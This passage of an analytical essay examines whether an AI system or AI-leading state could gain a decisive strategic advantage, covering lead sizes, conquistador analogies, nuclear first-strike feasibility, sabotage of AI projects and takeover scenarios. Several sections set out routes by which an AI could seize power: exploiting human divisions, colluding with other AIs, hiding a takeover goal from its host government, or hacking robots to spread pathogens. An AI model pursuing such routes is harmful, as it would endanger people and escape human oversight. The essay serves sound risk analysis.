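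## How large a lead over rivals would be enough?

An AI system that could have taken over the world of 2014 might fail today, because its opponents would have AI systems of their own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate this with numbered ability levels. An AI at level 30 might dominate rivals whose best AI is at level 15, but not rivals whose best AI is at level 29. If so, no level of ability is enough by itself to give an AI a decisive strategic advantage, and a list of the abilities it needs must also specify its rivals' abilities.

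In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) points out that rivals only need enough power to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to acquire than the power to dominate. The leader's advantage also has to last long enough for the leader to use it. Two German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the United States did not explode the first atomic bomb until July 1945, and even then it did not gain control of the world.

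### How a fixed lead becomes a larger gap

Suppose two developers follow exactly the same path, one of them six months behind the other. At first the leader is ahead by half a year of progress. Then its AI makes its research ten times faster. Six months later, the leader has made another five years of progress at the old pace, and its rival has only just reached the point where the leader's research sped up. The rival is still six months behind, but the gap in ability is ten times larger:

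gap in ability = pace of progress × lead in time.

The gap stays at five years of progress as long as both developers keep up the new pace. If progress slows again, perhaps because the easy discoveries have run out, the gap shrinks. The leader would then have only a limited time to exploit it.

### Kokotajlo's argument

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked on AI 2027, used this effect to argue that one project might gain a DSA even without a sudden intelligence explosion. He assumed a "soft takeoff", in which AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did but 10 to 100 times faster. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which he wrote later, gives an improved version of the argument:

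1. During and after the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough.
3. Technological leads of that length are fairly common, and an AI developer could plausibly have one.
4. The developer has a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for a few years.

Kokotajlo based the 30-year figure on imaginary wars, rating each side's strength with the Elo system from chess. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910, which would give it roughly a 90% chance of winning.

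The developer would not have to invent things faster than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everything others published as well as its own secrets, while its rivals could use only what was public and their own secrets. Kokotajlo did not expect spying to speed up as much as research, because spies still have to work their way into organisations. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, but took four more years to build its own. He also did not expect a shortage of money to force a leading developer to sell its secrets. By his account, the AI company DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

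Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a soft takeoff would give some project or AI the ability to take over. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology to itself and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. But Kokotajlo thought a company could keep secrets better than a whole economy, and would need to do so for a much shorter time.

### The mistake Kokotajlo found

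Kokotajlo later realised that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two developers who keep all their ideas secret to identical cars speeding up on a motorway slip road, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the second car is soon much less than three seconds behind.

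His model has each developer discovering ideas at a rate proportional to the number it can already use. Let *h* be the share of the leader's new ideas that it discovers itself and keeps secret, and *s* the factor by which overall progress speeds up. If progress accelerates exponentially, a gap in ideas of *G* and a delay of *T* become approximately

*G* × *s*ʰ and *T* × *s*ʰ⁻¹.

The table starts with a three-year lead and speeds up progress tenfold.

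| Share of new ideas kept secret | Gap, in years of progress at the old pace | How far behind the rival is |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 3 years |
| 30% | 6 | 7 months |
| 10% | 3.8 | 4.5 months |

Only complete secrecy produces the 30 years of progress that the argument requires. Kokotajlo concluded that if a leader is responsible for a small part of overall progress, keeping its three-year lead would be almost as hard as it would have been for a country in the twentieth century to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one.

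Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a DSA. The table doesn't support this if the other 70% is public. In that case the company would need other advantages, and he lists several. A leader attracts talented staff and investors, learns from its users' data, and can lobby for rules that hold back competitors.

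### Customers, coalitions and markets

The readers who criticised the original argument missed this mistake but found other weaknesses, including that followers could work together. Kokotajlo replied that AI progress depends heavily on small numbers of gifted people talking face to face, which is hard to arrange across companies. He also argued that a large coalition would leak ideas, which the leader could use while protecting its own. He added that the second to tenth most powerful countries could easily defeat the most powerful one together, but they rarely join forces.

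Critics, including Christiano, answered that the coalition could simply be the world economy rather than a special alliance. Companies pay to use one another's technology and spend the income on more research. A company that refuses to sell anything has less to spend on research and falls behind. Investors could cover its losses for a while, but in an economy growing so fast, those who could afford the leading project one year might be unable to the next.

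Christiano also thought the argument seemed to need a huge market failure. If computing power decides who wins, a project with more than everyone else combined must already account for a large share of the world's spending, and he would call such a project a coalition of states. If the project is small but wins because it has more computing power than any other single project, investors have overlooked an enormous opportunity to build a bigger one. If its ideas make it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over by selling products. Kokotajlo doubted that sales would be enough, because a government would eventually tax or nationalise the company, or competitors would copy it.

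Another reader suggested that a developer could earn money and keep its secrets by selling only the use of its technology, as Google does with its search engine. Leading AI companies now largely do this. A government could fund a secret project by taxing the AI industry, so it would not need to sell anything. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He and Kokotajlo mainly disagreed about companies.

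The lead a contender needs also depends on its initial size. Kokotajlo's figure of 30 years came from comparing the world's largest countries, each of which already had a sizeable share of the world's resources. One critic calculated that a project spending a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match the whole economy.

### Germany without its suppliers

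Readers objected to the comparison with 1939 Germany because its army depended on fuel, steel and munitions obtained partly through trade, and the world of 1910 could not have supplied them in the necessary amounts or quality. One reader expected the tanks to run out of fuel before they had conquered western Europe. Kokotajlo thought Germany could have seized European industry or reorganised its own economy within a year or two, but acknowledged that he was no historian. Another reader added that by the First World War armies could no longer rely on captured supplies, because countries used different railway gauges and sizes of artillery.

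The objection applies to AI as well. An AI with a lead in software would not automatically have the factories and suppliers needed to turn its designs into weapons. If its best designs need parts that nobody makes yet, it must either build the supply chain, which uses up its lead, or settle for designs that existing factories can produce. Its advantage in equipment will then be smaller than its advantage in knowledge.

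### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, Kokotajlo cites three European conquests of the early 1500s as evidence that a small contender could win with a modest lead.

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Aztec Empire | Inca Empire | Indian Ocean ports |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first, 1,000 in the final assault | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
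| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 in the final assault | Inca generals and a puppet emperor | Yes, through local conflicts |
| Epidemic | During the conquest | Before and during it | None that helped him |
| Political division | Subject peoples resented Aztec rule | Civil war | Rivalries between local powers |
| Time taken | About two years | 40 years to full control | About seven years |

Historians' figures vary a little. *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, gives Cortés 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. By any of these figures, his own force was tiny compared with an empire of several million people.

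Kokotajlo attributes the conquests of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso to their technology and their skill at strategy and diplomacy. Their weapons were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. Many of the Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage and gave orders through him. Kokotajlo infers that an AI might take over with only a small technological advantage and about as much extra cunning as these men had.

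Matthew Barnett objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to the civil war, and over the following years it killed between 60% and 90% of the population. Kokotajlo answered that even a 90% loss would only reduce the odds against the conquerors from 10,000 to one to 1,000 to one. Barnett replied that a society that has lost 90% of its people keeps less than 10% of its strength, because it may also lose its commanders and its harvest, and with them its ability to organise a defence.

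The order of events in Mexico somewhat favours Kokotajlo. By his reading, Cortés had captured the emperor and won over the Tlaxcalans, who became his main allies, before smallpox reached the Aztecs. But the disease came before the final assault, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* treats it as at least as important to the capture of the capital as Spanish strategy and resources. Kokotajlo at first accepted that he should limit his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew that limit after reading three long histories.

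Disease does not explain Afonso's success. However, he wanted only to hold strategic ports, which is much easier than ruling the empires behind them, and he had more support from home than the other two. His conquests show that a small force with good ships can control trade routes, which is far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

Native allies may be the best explanation of how so few Europeans won. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, the two armies were roughly similar in size, and about 98% of Cortés's soldiers were native allies. Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave after reading more of the history, describes military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings more allies for the next battle. An AI could do something similar by helping one human faction defeat another. It would need to find divisions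 to exploit, and its allies would have to underestimate the danger, as the Tlaxcalans did before the Spanish broke their treaties with them.

### The conquests that failed

Three successes cannot show how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo defends his choice of cases by noting that all three conquerors came from one small region within about 30 years, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas. This is a good reason to think the conquerors shared some advantage besides luck. But when someone at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, he estimated that half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He did not know how many attempts had failed elsewhere. Cortés and Pizarro themselves came close to failing several times.

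Many of the missing failures may be in Africa. Barnett points out that Europeans could not conquer most of it until the late nineteenth century, though many African societies had technology no better than that of the Aztecs and Incas. Kokotajlo replies that if malaria and other diseases kept Europeans out, Africa is not evidence against the power of technology and cunning. That seems fair, but it also makes disease decisive in both Africa and the Americas. A proper test would involve listing every expedition that set out to conquer a much larger society, recording its advantages, and counting how many succeeded.

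### The Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses a more modern case, the 1991 Gulf War, in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 forecast of the race to superintelligence. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in, but a coalition led by the United States won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough during a rapid intelligence explosion.

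The 1991 Gulf War is good evidence that an army can overwhelm another of similar size without a miraculous weapon. But the coalition had advantages besides technology. Its members were far richer than Iraq, had trained for decades to fight a stronger opponent, and bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began. They also aimed only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and they left the Iraqi government in power.

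Above all, the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them. Aschenbrenner's comparison works only if an AI can turn a year or two of software progress into decades' worth of working equipment. Many of the national security experts interviewed for OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) saw adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. An AI acting for itself would not have to persuade military leaders to change their habits, but it would still need time to produce the equipment.

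### Imitation and theft

Leaders also lose ground because others copy them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the view that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the best AI than to catch up with it. Followers can also use distillation, training their own model on the answers of a better one, so a company that sells access to its model reveals some of what it hoped to keep secret.

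Stealing the weights is quicker still. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where only level five protects against a determined effort by a powerful state. They think companies are very unlikely to reach level four or five within a few months. Aschenbrenner supports racing, which they oppose, but he agrees about theft. He expects that without much better security, China could steal an automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion.

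Even so, a stolen model goes out of date. A thief who copies the leader's best model once a year and does no research of its own will be six months behind on average. If progress sped up tenfold, those six months would contain five years of progress at the old pace. Thieves would have to steal more often as progress sped up, which Kokotajlo doubted they could do. They would also need enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it. When navies introduced new kinds of battleship, countries with good shipyards soon built their own, so a better design gave only a brief advantage. A lead in chips and factories would be harder to steal than a lead in software.

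A single discovery could still produce a very large gap. If AI systems find better algorithms, and those algorithms produce AI systems that find still better ones, the leader might advance through many levels of capability before anyone could copy it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard this as an open question, because such improvements may also have diminishing returns. Byrnes's brain-like AI would be the extreme case, since a developer that found the method a few months early might face rivals still using language models.

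### How long leads last now

AI models currently hold the lead only briefly. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article in The Decoder, gives figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 held first place for a year, and the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The leading model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader stayed in first place for about seven weeks.

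Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months, or 8 points on the index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The best score has risen by roughly 15 points a year since 2024, so an 8-point gap would normally take over six months to close. The average gap in months can differ from what the average gap in points implies because scores jump when new models are released.

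Kokotajlo's argument requires a lead of at least 0.3 years, or about 16 weeks, even if progress becomes 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. Seven weeks is less than half of this, while the four-month lead over open-weight models just exceeds it. These figures may understate a company's lead, because a company's new model can replace its own predecessor in first place and companies may have better unreleased models. A model can also take first place by a very small margin. The index measures performance on benchmarks, and nobody knows how many points of difference would matter in a conflict.

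### When the rivals are AI systems too

If the contender is an AI acting for itself, its lead over other AI systems matters only if they oppose it. *The Polarity Problem* imagines that each new human-level AI has a 10% chance of having values aligned with humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, people then have a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If there are 22 AIs and their values are independent, the chance that at least one is friendly is

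1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%.

A friendly AI only slightly behind the leader could warn people and help them resist. But companies train their models in similar ways, so the models' values are probably correlated. One friendly AI also might not be enough against 21 others.

If the AIs collude, as Karnofsky assumed, the relevant gap is between all of them and everyone else. An AI with 11% of the world's hardware would be outnumbered eight to one by loyal AIs if it acted alone, but only about 1.4 to one if AIs running on another 30% joined it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face organised without permission, but they had little reason to compete with one another.

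Colluding AIs might not need to get on well. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, Pizarro's men ended up fighting one another, and Afonso's rivals eventually had him demoted. They and their countrymen still conquered much of the territory they wanted. Kokotajlo expects that AIs could also take over while competing fiercely. By the time he reviewed his argument about leads, he thought the most plausible disaster was a group of powerful AI systems uniting to overthrow human rule, which does not require any one of them to be far ahead.

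A government that steals its rival's best model closes the gap between the two countries. But if the model itself has a hidden goal of taking over, the theft also gives it a second country's hardware and a copy that shares its goals. The government might retrain the copy, but it would first have to notice the hidden goal.

An AI might also act before it has a safe lead. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* considers AIs that foresee becoming weaker relative to other AIs, which gives them a reason to hurry. If a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, the current leader may never have a better chance than it has now. One of Kokotajlo's readers, by contrast, expected several AIs to have a DSA at different times and not use it, because none could be sure it would win.

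## What would it take to overcome nuclear-armed states?

A country or an AI system could be years ahead of everyone else and still be unable to dominate a rival that can destroy cities with nuclear weapons. In a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave two examples. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea. Neither advantage lets the richer side dictate to a nuclear-armed government on matters that government cares about enough, such as its own survival. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, expect this limit to hold for AI too, unless AI undermines nuclear deterrence.

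*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage a state could gain from an AI-designed "superweapon". "Subnuclear dominance" would let the state subdue its adversaries in many ways while their nuclear deterrent still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the state's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

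### The second strike

A second strike is a nuclear state's retaliation after an attack. As long as both sides can carry one out, attacking first is suicidal. States protect this ability by keeping their weapons in several kinds of places. The United States has missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, as well as bombers. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which can move between hiding places. Britain is an exception and relies on submarines alone.

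An attacker could destroy a nuclear-armed state's weapons before launch (a counterforce strike), cut its leaders off from their forces, intercept its missiles in flight, or not care about retaliation. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things the attacker must do at once: stop the victim from launching when it detects the attack, destroy the silos, find and destroy the submarines, find and destroy the mobile launchers, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks the obstacle has always been cost rather than physics, and that a country with a large AI lead might be able to afford such an attack by the mid-2030s.

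Simple arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Suppose the victim has *W* warheads it could use to retaliate, the strike destroys a share *e* of them, and missile defences stop a share *m* of the rest. The number that get through is

*L* = *W* × (1 − *e*) × (1 − *m*).

For a country with 200 such warheads:

| Share destroyed | Warheads left | Get through if defences stop half | Get through if defences stop 90% |
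|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 95% | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 99% | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

A strike that destroys 95% of 200 warheads leaves ten, enough to hit ten cities. If the attacker has no missile defence and wants a 99% chance that no warheads survive, it needs a 99.995% chance of destroying each one, assuming that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'.

In practice, the warheads' chances of survival would not be independent, because many warheads can share a submarine. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200. If the whole arsenal of 200 were on one submarine, an attacker with a 95% chance of sinking it would escape retaliation 19 times out of 20 and face all 200 warheads the other time. An average of ten warheads would still survive, but that average is of little use to a leader who can attack only once.

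Rodriguez (2026) concludes, in a summary of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, that a 95% effective first strike would change little, because the surviving 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do enormous damage. Winter-Levy describes a long debate on this point. Most academics think that anything short of near-total success is pointless, while supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. How much damage is acceptable is a political question, so how effective a first strike must be depends on who is attacking and what is at stake.

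### Finding submarines and trucks

Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy because they are hard to find. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, sound travels through it in complicated ways, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. An AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for their wakes on the surface.

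Pimpale thinks large constellations of radar satellites could detect some of these wakes, and laser-equipped satellites could detect even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Both would give only occasional glimpses, so the attacker would also need underwater drones to follow each submarine. Winter-Levy objects that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and that most drones have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. Better AI would help drones operate alone, but it would do less to improve their battery life or signal range.

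Submarine crews can also respond by jamming sensors or using decoys that play recordings of a submarine, and Russia and China can keep their submarines in home waters, where they are easier to protect. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Soviet submarines did go through a period of weakness, however. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking them, since they were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy thinks the Navy was never good enough at this to carry out a disarming strike.

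Mobile launchers look like an easier problem for AI. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and an AI could search them for launchers. This might shrink the area an attacker has to bomb by orders of magnitude. But Lalwani notes that defenders have cheap countermeasures, such as putting nets over roads, using decoy trucks, digging tunnels, and moving at night or under cloud. In a crisis, they could also shoot down the satellites, and none of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's.

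AI may also help the defenders hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts fears of a disarming strike with the view of RAND researcher Edward Geist that AI could make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine". An attacker would then have less reason to trust its data, even though it had more.

Pimpale avoids part of the problem by assuming a surprise attack in peacetime. In his longer analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he points out that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations. Only a few submarines at sea would then be hard to find. This makes the attack much more feasible, but it now depends on secrecy instead of on finding the launchers. The attacker would have to coordinate its forces for months without a leak. A nervous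 rival could quickly send its launchers onto the roads, and an opponent's growing lead in AI is the sort of thing that would make it nervous.

### Cutting leaders off from their weapons

A nuclear state can retaliate only if its leaders learn of an attack, decide what to do and get the order to their forces. The United States has more than 150 systems that support this, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Some command bunkers in other countries may be 700 metres underground, deep enough that they might survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI does little to help an attacker destroy these bunkers, since the difficulty is reaching them rather than finding them.

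Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that hacking is the most plausible way for AI to make a difference. The networks that control nuclear weapons probably contain weaknesses, and AI systems are already good at finding them in software. But governments guard these networks more closely than almost any others, use several independent channels, and will have AI defenders too. An attacker that breaks in early also risks being discovered, which could start a war. A cyberattack might therefore be more useful for delaying retaliation than for preventing it.

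Delaying the victim's response could be valuable to an attacker. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, which may give the victim time to launch before it arrives. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast would arrive much sooner, and Pimpale doubts that leaders could assess the attack and respond in time. He considers this the part of a first strike that depends least on AI, but insufficient because the victim's submarines at sea would survive.

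Even a complete loss of communication might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens if the country appears to have been destroyed. Winter-Levy says Russia's Dead Hand system can trigger retaliation automatically, but Pimpale, relying partly on a retired Soviet general, thinks it only transfers authority to officers in a bunker. On either account, killing Russia's leaders would not reliably disarm it.

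### Intercepting what survives

Missile defence reduces how thorough the first strike has to be. But in under 30 minutes, the system must detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, separate warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's.

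By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of a hit. Suppose it faced the ten warheads left by a 95% effective strike and fired four interceptors at each. If misses were independent, it would stop any one warhead with probability

1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 96%,

and all ten with probability 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. That is a one-in-three chance of losing at least one city, with nearly every interceptor gone and no allowance for decoys.

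AI could improve these odds by predicting trajectories faster and recognising decoys, but Pimpale's main hope is cheaper interceptors. He asks how much one side must spend to offset the other's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defence loses this race, but it would win if AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's missile stayed at the same price.

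This example requires costs to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale predicts a fall of only about tenfold by the mid-2030s, at which point the interceptor would cost as much as the missile. His evidence suggests that even a tenfold fall would be difficult. At two rocket companies, research and development took 28% to 48% of spending, and administration took 21% to 22%. If AI did all this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to cut the cost of producing and launching the rockets by 70% to 80%. Pimpale thinks much of that cost also comes from intellectual work. For example, a satellite instrument that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

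A rich attacker might be able to afford missile defence even if it cost more than the missiles it had to stop. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which would cost $100 billion at $1 million each, a sum a superpower could afford. But rivals would see the interceptors being launched and could build more missiles and decoys. They could also use weapons that even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a claimed range of thousands of miles, and a state could smuggle a small nuclear bomb into an enemy's territory before a war.

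### A plan nobody can rehearse

Engineers usually make a complicated system reliable by running it, watching it fail and fixing it, but a state cannot do this with a first strike. It cannot practise destroying every enemy submarine, and testing malicious software on the enemy's real command network might look like the start of an attack. It would have to test the software on a simulation instead, which Winter-Levy points out is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

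The attacker could rehearse some parts of the operation by hunting its own submarines or trying to find its own trucks under nets. This would show how well its sensors work, but not which decoys the enemy is holding in reserve. An engineer needs about 300 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time. The attacker would have no trials of the full operation before the war.

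An attacker needs confidence as well as capability. Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials said that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust that no countermeasure had fooled the AI, then launch hundreds or thousands of warheads on that basis. If anyone suspected that the AI had goals of its own, there would be even less reason to trust its assurance.

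### Accepting retaliation

An attacker willing to lose cities needs much less to overcome a nuclear-armed state. Pimpale expects that authoritarian governments, and countries already at war, might tolerate more damage than a democracy at peace. The attacker's willingness to kill also matters. He argues that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, reducing deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. That might weaken the taboo against such an attack, but it would not make the attack more likely to succeed.

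The restraint American leaders showed during their early nuclear monopoly may not predict how an AI would act. Human governments answer to a public and expect to live with the consequences of their actions, and an AI acting for itself might have neither reason to hold back.

### When would a lead in AI be enough?

Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War to argue that a lead of a few years could be decisive. He thinks superintelligence would give an advantage even against nuclear deterrents, and writes that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

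*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out what it would take for AI to provide a decisive strategic advantage over nuclear-armed states. The AI must produce an extremely rapid or sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could match a gradual one. It must also undermine their ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. And if rivals can see early on where a project is heading, they can interfere before it gets there. The paper accepts that superintelligence would provide this advantage only for the sake of argument, to show that a race for it would be dangerous even on the assumptions of those who favor the race, so it is not evidence that superintelligence would do so.

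Winter-Levy and Lalwani ask whether AI progress would turn into a military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. They take seriously the possibility that a very fast intelligence explosion could open a "window of vulnerability", but they expect testing, new military doctrine and political decisions to lag behind the technology.

Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare a first strike after gaining a large enough AI lead, and he puts the present American lead over China at about seven months. With a lead that short, China would have similar AI long before the weapons were ready. Faster AI research would not speed up the building of satellites and interceptors to the same extent.

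Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites and have time to respond, but they might not notice that an AI had become much better at interpreting intelligence its owner already collected. A hidden improvement of this kind is the most credible way for a short lead to threaten deterrence, though it would help only with finding weapons.

### Sabotage before the lead is decisive

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that any state close to a strategic monopoly can expect rivals to sabotage its AI project, because they would fear the resulting AI whether or not that state could control it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

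The sabotage could begin with spying and then move to tampering with training data, cyberattacks on cooling or power, and finally missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still use hackers or insiders. If they are right, gaining a DSA requires surviving an attack during the months or years before the advantage exists.

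This may give the rest of the world little protection, because a rival has to know when to act. Katzke and Futerman expect energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers to reveal a large project. But Pimpale warns that sabotage works only if it comes early, before the leader has trained AIs clever enough to keep the lead. At that stage, the evidence of danger is also weakest and a government would find it hardest to justify an attack.

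Destroying computers might also cause only a short delay. If an attack had destroyed 90% of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 but spared the chip factories, that year's projected production of 25 million would have replaced the losses in six or seven months. A government could also give all its surviving chips to its best developer, which would then have as many as before if it had started with a tenth of the country's chips. Attacking the factories would cause a longer delay, but it would harm the attacker's own chip supply and leave the algorithms intact.

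The owner of the data centres may have nuclear weapons too. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might gamble that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war. Still, fear of retaliation would restrain the saboteur as well as the leading state. Secret sabotage carries less risk, and Hendrycks and his co-authors note that it is easier to hide because training is unpredictable. But sabotage that looks like bad luck slows the project without deterring anyone. And if Byrnes is right that a few hundred graphics cards are enough, a rival might never find the project.

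Sabotage therefore seems more likely to delay a contender than to stop it permanently, though a delay could matter a great deal to a contender whose lead is only seven months.

### Deterring an AI that has no cities

The threat of nuclear retaliation deters a state because its leaders value its people, its territory and their own lives. An AI acting for itself might value none of these. It has no population to threaten, and copies of it elsewhere might keep running after an attack. It might therefore be more willing than any government to accept retaliation.

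An AI system would have something to lose in a nuclear war. Its data centres and power supply are large, fragile and mostly in known places, and until machines can replace people, it depends on the workers who maintain them. A nuclear war could destroy much of the electricity grid and the chip industry even if nobody aimed at the AI. An AI that planned to survive would therefore have good reason to avoid one, and governments could threaten its hardware much as they threaten one another's cities.

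That threat works only if the governments know whom to threaten. Early-warning systems are designed to detect missiles and would not detect an AI that was gaining influence over officials or running a company through human agents. *Superintelligence Strategy* includes a scenario in which an AI hacks household and factory robots, uses them to spread several pathogens, and rebuilds industry at its own pace once resistance has collapsed. The AI relies on governments not understanding what is happening until they can no longer respond, so it never has to disarm a nuclear state.

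The nuclear weapons would remain, however. A submarine crew at sea might escape the pathogens and have enough warheads to destroy many of the AI's data centres, if the crew worked out what had happened and knew where to aim. An AI that wanted lasting control would have to find the submarine or wait until the crew ran out of food.

Governments that did identify the AI would often have better options than nuclear weapons. If it ran in their own country, they could cut the power or send soldiers. If it had spread to several nuclear-armed countries, each government would need the others to act as well, and none could safely bomb the others' data centres. If the AI still appeared loyal to its host government, that government would treat a foreign attack on the AI's servers as an attack on the country, so its nuclear deterrent would also protect the AI.

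## Could an AI system succeed with less than these estimates assume?

An AI might succeed with much less than most of the higher estimates in earlier sections assume if people supply some of what it needs or don't realise that they should oppose it. For example, an AI that its host government trusts can gain the protection of a nuclear arsenal without having built or defeated one. Those estimates leave out this kind of help and assume the AI has to find its own hardware, build its own weapons and beat opponents who know it is an enemy.

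### A major strategic advantage

Kaj Sotala, who researches AI risk, thinks writers on the subject have relied too much on one story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics can then reject one step of the story and dismiss the danger as a whole. Sotala's book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* collects other ways things could go wrong.

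Some of them end in catastrophe without giving the AI a DSA. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), a summary of the chapter, Sotala says an AI has a "major strategic advantage" if its advantages are enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. His threshold for a catastrophe is again ten million deaths.

An AI could have a major strategic advantage without being superintelligent. It might need only one "crucial capability", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, strong enough to overcome the world's defences in that area. Some kinds of mass killing take no unusual intelligence, since anyone with authority over a large nuclear arsenal could start a world war. In an online discussion, one commenter imagined an AI that was good only at planning a nuclear war. He thought it would be useless to most owners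 but might give the United States, Russia or China a temporary decisive strategic advantage, though he doubted that any of them would risk using it.

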